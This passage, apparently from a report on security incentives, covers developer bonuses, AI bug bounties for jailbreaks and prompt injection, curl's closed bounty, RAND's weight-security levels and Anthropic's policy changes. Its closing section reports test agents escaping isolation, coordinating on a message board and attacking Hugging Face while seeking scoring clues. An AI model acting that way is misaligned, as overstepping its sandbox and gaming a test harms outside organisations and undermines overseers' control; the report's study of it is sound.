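The researchers list other limits. They assigned whole course sections to the two bonuses, and three of the four instructors taught only one group, so a more demanding instructor could have caused a difference between the groups. They did not try to break into the games, and a scanner counts a trivial issue the same as a severe one. The participants were students with no formal security training, who worked for marks over one semester. Professionals might respond differently to money, especially if they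 already have other targets to meet. The design is worth repeating with more teams, but this experiment is at most weak evidence that such bonuses work.

### Paying for a number

People who earn money for improving a number may do so without improving what it is meant to measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. In the Klagenfurt scheme, a team could leave easy issues in its code during the first sprint and collect points for removing them in the second. A team that kept a low, steady density of issues would earn nothing. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious signs of such tricks in the teams' records, but admit that subtle ones would be hard to detect.

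Density also falls when a team writes more code, so doubling the number of lines without adding an issue would earn five points. By the third sprint, teams in the security group had written an average of about 11,100 lines, compared with 6,800 in the quality group, partly because the security teams were larger. Teams in both groups averaged about 560 issues. Writing more code with the same number of issues can reflect better work, and nothing suggests that students padded their programs. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and lowering the density by adding code doesn't remove any flaws.

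A company can tie pay more closely to particular threats. *Incentive-Based Software Security* (Rass and Pinzger, 2023) proposes listing the threats to a product, the defences against each and the tests that show whether a defence is in place. The team's score is the share of these tests it has passed. Each member's bonus depends on their Shapley value, which is how much the score rises when they join, averaged over every order in which the team could have formed.

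For example, suppose Ana alone could satisfy two of ten tests and Ben alone could satisfy three, but together they satisfy eight. Ana adds two if she comes first and five if she joins Ben, so her average is 3.5. Ben adds three if he comes first and six if he joins Ana, so his average is 4.5. If each test is worth $100, Ana receives $350 and Ben receives $450. Someone who adds nothing to any possible team receives nothing, which discourages free riding.

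It is hard to tell who improved security, because several people may work on a repair that only one of them submits, and the software may merge their changes under one name. The Klagenfurt experiment therefore paid every member of a team equally, which avoided disputes over credit but allowed a student to benefit from the others' work. New code can also create threats that are missing from a fixed list of tests until someone reviews it. In the meantime, a developer can earn a bonus for closing old weaknesses while opening new ones.

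### Bonuses for machine-learning teams

A code scanner would miss most of the weaknesses that are specific to machine learning, because they lie in the model weights. A team could fix every line the scanner flags in an AI agent's code and still have a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email. A better measure is the share of test attacks that succeed, but a team that knows the tests can train the model to resist those and little else. The team could also get a perfect score by adding a filter that blocks nearly everything.

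A sensible bonus would therefore also depend on how many ordinary tasks the model completes and how well it resists new attacks devised by people who do not share in the bonus. But engineers judged mainly on accuracy would still have little reason to accept a less accurate model for a small security bonus.

Even an honestly measured score can be too imprecise to base pay on. Suppose one version of a model obeys 0.4% of injected instructions and the next obeys 0.2%. Testers would need about 12,000 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. With 500 attempts on each, they would expect two successful attacks on the first version and one on the second, so luck could easily decide who gets the bonus.

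Preventing data poisoning is harder still to reward, because the people who collect the data may have changed jobs before the damage appears in another team's product. A company could hold back part of the bonus for a year or two and reduce it if someone finds a serious weakness during that time. It could also reward work that it can check immediately, such as recording where data came from and keeping a clean copy for retraining. These precautions are useful, but a team can take them all and still release a model that is easy to fool.

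## Paying outsiders to find flaws

A bonus for secure work rewards whatever the company's own tests measure. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, including ones the staff never thought to test for. Several AI companies now run bounties for their models, but they exclude many attacks specific to machine learning. AI systems have also made flaw reports so easy to write that some older bounties have closed.

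### How a bounty works

The company first publishes its scope, a list of the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. An outsider who finds such a flaw reports it, often through a platform such as HackerOne, with proof that lets the staff reproduce it. If the staff confirm the flaw, the company pays, and it pays more for serious flaws. Usually only the first person to report a flaw earns anything, which encourages quick reporting. The company pays nothing for unsuccessful searches.

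Most bounties also limit disclosure. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) says the company pays researchers only if they give it time to fix a flaw before publishing. Google adds that "we buy bugs, not silence", so researchers may publish afterwards.

A firm may still prefer not to know about a flaw. Once someone reports it, staff have to check the report, repair the flaw and perhaps warn customers. If someone later sues, the report is evidence that the firm knew. When customers bear most of the harm, not knowing can cost the firm less, as it did for the payment companies that waited for others to discover new frauds. Such a firm can advertise a bounty but limit its scope to exclude the flaws it least wants to hear about, though there can also be good reasons for a narrow scope.

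### What AI companies pay for

| Bounty | Pays for | Excludes | Top award |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty (March 2026) | Prompt injection against other people's agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards | Other flaws | $50,000 |
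| Google, AI bounty (October 2025) | Harmful actions, data theft, help with phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks, and prompt injection that harms nobody else | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the first award, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports Google's. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among Google's exclusions, but according to Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door qualifies. Anthropic and Microsoft have offered similar sums. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters that block help with weapons, and that year Microsoft offered up to $30,000 in its bounty program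 for Copilot assistants.

In 2024, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its reward program. They usually affect only the user's own session, so it is hard to say whom they harm. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which they must do if only the first reporter earns the reward. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so paying for each would not bring the company noticeably closer to a safe model. Google planned instead to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would pay for effort rather than for each discovery.

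OpenAI's biology bounty avoids most of these problems by narrowing the question. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five dangerous biology questions in a set. The harm is clear, because such a prompt might help someone make a weapon, and only the first success earns the full reward. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the award and made the programme permanent. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

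A flaw is harder to prove in a model than in ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs. Google's staff sometimes could not tell whether a report was wrong, whether they were testing it incorrectly, or whether the attack worked only once in a hundred attempts. OpenAI (2026) therefore pays for a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If it works 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of reproducing it. The rule saves a lot of work, but it excludes attacks that rarely succeed and could still do great damage if many agents read the same text.

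Google received more than 140 reports in its first year of AI bounties and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make changes, which was similar to the rate for its other products. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. These totals cover only what researchers found within Google's scope, so they provide little information about jailbreaks.

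### Researchers who test without permission

A researcher who stays within a bounty's rules normally has the company's permission to test. Studying an attack the bounty excludes may break the terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material. A jailbreak study has to do both. The company can close the researcher's account mid-study. It could also sue for breach of contract, and hacking laws written before such models existed leave room for further legal threats. Even if few companies would sue, a careful university lawyer may advise against the work.

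*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "safe harbour" in which developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The promise about accounts matters because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't test a model without access to it. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a developer could let an independent body vet applicants or review suspensions.

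*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, added proposals for a standard flaw report form, bounties with a broader scope and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a report to only one developer leaves the others exposed. But a developer that passes on a report helps its competitors, and may have paid for that report. Each developer would rather receive reports than share them. This is a reason to have a body that sells no models pass them on.

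Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI's public bounty accepts safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, and its staff pass reports between this programme and the security one. Google's usage policy makes exceptions for educational and scientific purposes, and researchers can report flaws through the feedback buttons in its products. None of these measures is a general promise not to act against researchers who work in good faith.

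### The closure of curl's bounty

Bounties for ordinary software had a different problem. In 2019, a bounty opened for curl, a free program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the bounty paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

In May 2025 curl received a detailed report of an attack, with debugger output. The function it described did not exist, and the output was invented. Stenberg wasted a lot of time on it. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, curl received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, while the share that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5%. Early in 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability.

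Stenberg tried to discourage such reports before ending the bounty. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026 he announced that the bounty would close, and it ended on 1 February. He moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

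| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025, with a bounty | Fairly stable | Over 15% |
| 2025, with a bounty | Twice the 2024 rate | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026, no bounty | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The figures for spring 2026 come from Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. Removing the reward may not be the main reason the reports improved. In late February, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl security moves again* that the flood had largely dried up, though he thought the move to GitHub might have contributed. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributed the later improvement mainly to better AI tools, since many other projects saw the same change. By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared, although every one of the hundreds he had received in recent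 months involved AI.

Maintainers still had to read the good reports, and they were now receiving more of them. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. From 26 October it asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that volunteers could help assess them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it.

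### When a report costs almost nothing to write

The flood of false reports follows from a simple calculation. Someone who cares only about money will send a report when

chance that it is accepted × reward > cost of writing it

If finding and documenting a flaw costs $400 and the reward is $500, the report is worth sending only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. If an AI system reduces the cost to $1, a chance above 0.2% is enough. For a $10,000 reward, even a one-in-9,000 chance is enough, which helps explain why, as Stenberg complained, submitters claimed that every report was critical.

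The project pays to check each report, so a false report is an externality, a cost that its sender doesn't bear. Suppose each check costs $100. When 15% of reports are real, the project spends about $670 for each real flaw. At 5% it spends $2,000, and at 0.2% it spends $50,000. Raising the reward increases the cost per real flaw, because reports that are less likely to be real become worth sending.

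Turso, a database company that closed its bounty in May 2026, described the same imbalance in IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, saying that a report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them cost $128,000, or about $400 for every dollar spent on the scan. Contrast sells security software, so it had a reason to choose a dramatic example, but the arithmetic is plausible.

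A deposit that reporters lose when a report fails would shift some of the cost back to them. With a $100 deposit and a $500 reward, a report that costs $1 to produce is worth submitting only if its chance of success exceeds about 17%. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for real flaws, which would deter anyone who expected to be right less than half the time. However, a deposit also deters honest people who are unsure, and a project that keeps the deposits makes money by rejecting reports. Where there is no reward, as at curl now, reporters who paid a deposit could lose money but not earn any.

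A reputation system burdens honest reporters less. A platform could limit how many reports a new account may send and relax the limit as its owner submits good ones. Stenberg wants tools of this kind because bans don't stop people who can open another account. But a strict system shuts out newcomers, some of whom find serious flaws. In July 2026, GitHub separated reporters by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

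Companies can also pay for repairs. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne ran for open-source software, had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*. HackerOne paused the program in March 2026. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty and suggested that researchers try its rewards for patches instead. AI systems can also produce bad patches with little effort. In a test by the security firm 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. If a reward depends on the project accepting the patch, someone still has to review it.

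Google said that the vast majority of automated submissions to its open-source bounty were invalid. At curl, which had stopped paying for reports, most recent ones described real problems. This contrast fits the idea that rewards attract invalid reports, but the two projects may judge validity differently. Google could be counting minor bugs and out-of-scope flaws as invalid, while curl's maintainers often find such reports useful.

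### Why researchers publish more attacks than defences

Academic publishing also rewards people for finding flaws, with papers and reputation instead of money. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and sorted them by their main contribution. Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Apruzzese and colleagues had found a similar tilt towards attacks.

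The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which overviews Zhang included. One, on attacks against models whose workings are hidden, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. If a paper counts once for each overview that cites it, the ratio across all 16 overviews is 1.40. Leaving out the first overview lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the second instead raises it to 1.92. The difference between types of venue is more informative, though it too depends on which papers the overviews cite. Attacks outnumber defences among the cited papers from each of the four major security conferences, while defences slightly outnumber attacks among those from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences.

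Zhang argues that defence papers have to meet a higher standard than attack papers. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, withstand attackers who know about it and leave the model useful. A later attack can also discredit a defence, whereas a weakness may remain interesting after someone has fixed it. A university laboratory can demonstrate an attack but may lack the money or access to build a defence into a commercial product. Companies that build one may keep it secret, so the published record probably understates how much defensive work exists.

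Publishing more on attacks than on defences could be appropriate while researchers are still learning how systems fail. Zhang accepts this for newer areas but doubts it for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for over a decade. Others might reply that there are enough defence papers but too few defences in use, because many proposed defences slow systems down or require expensive changes. The trouble that Mink and colleagues' interviewees had with research papers supports this, since more of the same kind would not have helped them much. Zhang partly agrees and would also reward engineering and maintenance, but does not propose a specific way to do so.

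### Who pays for the repair

A bounty makes flaws easier to find, which is useful only if someone can repair them. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but people had to write most of the repairs. Eleven of the 41 genuine problems were still open about two weeks later. Refusing the service's reports would have been risky too, because it had earlier found one of curl's worst flaws in years.

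The companies that rely on curl bear little of this burden. During the July break, curl continued to serve customers with paid support contracts, which gave other companies a reason to buy one, but none did. Stenberg (2026) concluded in *What the bliss taught us* that they were not worried. Free riding is another possible explanation, because a repair for one customer soon reaches all curl users.

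Models are usually harder to repair than ordinary software. Suppose a researcher reports an injection with an expected loss of $200,000 for the company and $1 million for its customers, and that retraining the model would cost $500,000. Retraining is worthwhile overall because it would prevent $1.2 million in expected losses, but it isn't worthwhile for the company, which bears only $200,000 of them. This is true whether the company paid $20,000 for the report or nothing.

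If publishing the flaw would drive away customers and cost the company more than $300,000, retraining becomes worthwhile for the company too. The freedom to publish may therefore encourage repairs more than a larger reward would, but a non-disclosure agreement removes that freedom. There is a good case for secrecy when a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. For most other flaws, a researcher can give the company a fixed period to act and then publish. If the company can't fully repair the model by then, customers at least learn what not to trust the model to do. For this reason CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends informing users as well as vendors.

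## Frontier labs and the protection of model weights

A developer can retrain a model to fix a reported flaw, but it can't take back weights that a thief has copied. Frontier labs have a commercial reason to prevent such thefts, but other people may have more to lose, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Strong protection also slows a lab's research relative to its competitors'.

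### Who loses from a theft

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with a stolen model would cost less than half a cent. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral.

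A lab whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it loses money mainly if the thief competes with it. A criminal who sold cheap access to the stolen model would compete with the lab. A foreign intelligence service that secretly used the model for hacking would hardly affect the lab's sales, though it might do far more harm to everyone else. The lab may therefore have the least incentive to guard against the thieves the public has most reason to fear. Even a lab that takes theft seriously may turn down protection whose benefits to society would exceed its cost.

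### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
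| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

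The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. If only one megabyte per second can leave the machines, the model can still send out more than 100,000 words a second, but copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would hardly affect legitimate use. Others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

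Some experts said a lab can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Researchers who lose access have to work through restricted software, which makes some experiments slower or impossible. At SL4, a lab may also have to set up its data centres differently, because it can no longer trust ordinary hardware at critical points. At SL5, engineers aren't allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault.

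Confidential computing, an expensive measure that had broad support, keeps weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip, where even the data centre's administrators can't read them. The same hardware can hide a customer's data from the lab. Some business customers may pay for that, which gives labs a commercial reason to adopt the technology, much as faster loading gave developers a reason to adopt safetensors. Confidential computing was not ready for large-scale use when RAND published its study.

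RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimated that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but would need at least five years and government support for SL5. How well the top levels would work is uncertain. Some of RAND's experts believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

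### What labs claim and who has checked

Labs disclose little about which of these levels they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no lab had stated it publicly.

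Anthropic says it has applied its own standard, ASL-3, to its more capable models since May 2025. ASL-3 excludes theft by sophisticated insiders, unlike the similarly named SL3, which RAND designed to cover insiders as well as outside criminals.

Anthropic says that, within months of its first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models, and that OpenAI has called for extending similar protection to AI chips. OpenAI's call is a weaker commitment than a promise to use the technology by a certain date. Anthropic wrote a paper on the subject with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular.

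Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. Gekker and colleagues write that organisations and regulators still lack practical methods for verifying whether a company meets AI security standards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its own main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and their safeguards. It must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has reached a high threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review.

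These reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. That makes them more independent than the laboratories that vendors choose under the Common Criteria. But their role under the policy is to assess the report's information and reasoning, and the policy does not require anyone to try to steal the weights as a test.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

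Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each specifying the safeguards against misuse and theft that a model would need once it became capable enough. The policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

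The pledge changed incentives inside the company because a missing safeguard now delays a model's launch. Without the pledge, a missing safeguard would affect the people launching the model only if something went wrong. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against weapons questions, and says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the filters anyway.

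Several revisions changed what the company had promised about security:

| Version | Relevant change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with required results, and stopped requiring ASL-2 security to prevent people from training imitations on a model's answers |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security must stop |
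| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the general pledge to pause, and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Limited guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in the same month that it first applied the standard. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the standard hardly changed the risk. The first point is plausible, but a single thief who published the weights online could give many people a model without safeguards.

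Under version 3.0, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to research much stronger security. It now recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for the whole industry at higher levels of capability, but does not promise to reach that level alone. Its roadmap sets goals that the company describes as public but not binding.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The US government had become less willing to regulate AI. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to introduce, as RAND had said of SL5. If careful developers paused while others continued, Anthropic argued, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would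 defeat their purpose.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's voluntary promises are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to avoid any precaution that would seriously interfere with its business. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds the company. Customers and rivals can't rely on it if the company may withdraw it once keeping it looks expensive.

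Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it required a pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused. The policy's history still shows how weakly a voluntary promise binds. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and no outside body can block them. The pledge seems to have influenced behaviour while the burden of compliance was manageable, which is valuable, but Anthropic withdrew it when it expected that burden to rise sharply.

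The company may still choose to pause, and it has kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into outside systems during tests.

### Two labs that would both rather be secure

Competition can keep labs from protecting their weights even when every lab wants better protection. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called this a market failure. It argued that labs that invest enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risk falling behind the others (IFP 2025).

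Suppose two labs share a market worth $10 billion a year. If they work at the same speed, each earns $5 billion. If only one secures its weights against states, it falls behind and earns $2 billion, while the other earns $8 billion. Security costs $1 billion a year. A lab without it loses an expected $1 billion a year to theft and costs its rival another $1 billion, because the thief's copy competes with both. These invented numbers give the following yearly profits:

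| | Lab B secures its weights | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures its weights | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion | A: $0, B: $7 billion |
| Lab A does not | A: $7 billion, B: $0 | A: $3 billion, B: $3 billion |

Each lab earns $4 billion if both secure their weights and $3 billion if neither does. But if B secures its weights, A earns $7 billion by not securing its own, instead of $4 billion. If B doesn't, A earns $3 billion by not securing its own, instead of nothing. A therefore earns more without security whatever B does, and the same is true for B. As a result, neither lab secures its weights, and each earns $3 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm to the public, which would make the result worse.

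A lab benefits from security measures that prevent likely thefts and barely slow research, whatever its rivals do, so these measures don't create the dilemma. Anthropic was able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, which is consistent with this. The dilemma arises when protection slows a lab significantly, which is more likely at SL4 and SL5.

### Verification, shared standards and public money

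Each lab could promise to secure its weights as long as the others do. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match the safeguards of its competitors with highly capable models, delaying its own models if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all of them can contain catastrophic risks. Verification would supply the information needed to know whether such conditions apply, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

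The sooner a check reveals cheating, the less a lab gains from it. In the example, a lab that secretly drops its protection gains $3 billion a year until its rival finds out. If the rival then drops its protection too, each lab loses $1 billion a year compared with both staying secure. A lab that hid its cheating for a year would therefore come out ahead unless the competition lasted more than three years afterwards. If inspectors exposed it after a month, three months of these losses would cancel the gain. This reasoning fails if a short lead lets one lab win the whole market permanently.

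A shared standard can work without such patience if breaking it is expensive enough. In the table, a lab gains $3 billion by leaving its weights unprotected, whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than $3 billion, whether a fine or lost sales, makes security the better choice for both. Gekker and colleagues suggest baseline requirements for all labs, with market access depending on the level of security a lab has reached. Inspectors would still have to check compliance, and a foreign lab outside the rules would leave the others facing the same problem. Anthropic therefore wants countries to harmonise their requirements.

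Public money may not be enough to make labs secure their weights if it covers only the direct cost. Suppose the government pays the whole $1 billion cost of security. A lab that secures its weights now earns $5 billion if its rival does too and $1 billion if it doesn't, but leaving them unprotected would earn it $7 billion or $3 billion, respectively. Security also slows the lab down, which costs it more than the equipment would. If public research also removed the slowdown, each lab would earn $1 billion more with security than without it, whatever the other did.

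The money would therefore do most good if it made secure research nearly as fast as ordinary research. IFP has also proposed a national programme on secure hardware, software, facilities and staff, which would let the United States move to SL5 if it had to. A task force run by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology has a similar aim. The institute's *Comments to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) describe it as enabling labs to deploy SL5 within one to three months of deciding to. That timeline is compatible with Gekker and colleagues' estimate of at least five years only if most of the work happens before the decision. More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI labs, were contributing to the effort, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

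Waiting to see whether SL5 becomes necessary could leave too little time to reach it. A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, pointed out that secure data centres take years to build, whereas leading models improve within months.

### The 2026 agenda and its authors' interests

Gekker and colleagues, mainly from RAND and Irregular, published their agenda in July 2026 to show where money and effort would improve AI security most. They interviewed five experts, out of 30 invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each would take, and two researchers counted the existing work on it. The cost-effectiveness score was

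average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" here includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.5 | 0.17 |
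| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert test attacks ("red-teaming") | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Free online collection of security resources | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance and the partnerships sixth. But if one of 14 experts changes a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average rises by about 6.4 points. The first and tenth projects are less than 12 points apart, so two such changes could reverse their order. The ranking can separate projects that many experts considered vital from those that few did, but the exact positions mean little. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited partly through professional networks and that the conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings.

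The partnerships scored poorly on cost-effectiveness, and the agenda instead bases its case for them on the externality. Each further layer of security costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public, so no lab can justify the top levels commercially. Governments also have resources that labs can't buy, such as counterintelligence services, guarded sites and the ability to test defences with a state's hacking methods. Gekker and colleagues propose that governments share the cost through direct funding, tax incentives or contracts that depend on a verified security level.

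This argument supports public spending on SL5 more than on the lower levels, which the same authors expect labs to reach with their own money. If a government offered to pay for everything, labs could postpone work they would otherwise have done. Paying only for verified results above SL4 would reduce that risk, but inspectors would first need reliable auditing methods.

Irregular sells audits and test attacks to AI labs and governments. Three of the agenda's authors work there, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The disclosure statement says that several recommendations, including those on audits, red-teaming specifications and partnerships, match the company's services and could expand its market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and other recommendations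 would favour those tools.

RAND tried to offset these interests through peer review. The reviewers had no financial stake in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before they started. RAND asked them whether the method could favour the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review can catch a biased scoring rule or an exaggerated conclusion, but it is less able to show which projects a different group of experts would have proposed.

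The scores are somewhat reassuring, because the project rated most important was a government strategy and the one rated most cost-effective was a free collection of resources, and neither is Irregular's main business. However, audits and red-teaming specifications had the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores. Labs can't rely on each other's promises without some form of inspection, so the argument for auditing doesn't depend on those scores. The choice of who should carry out the audits deserves more suspicion.

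The field is also so small that the same people worked on several of its main sources. Sella Nevo of RAND was first author of the 2024 study and a senior author of the 2026 agenda, and also wrote IFP's proposal for a national programme. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on both the study and the agenda. These publications agree on the need for public money, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

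## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests

Frontier labs test how well their models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. In 2026, models from several labs escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The labs decided how securely to run the tests, but outsiders suffered much of the harm.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

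In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. They gained nothing, because the check they were trying to get around did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

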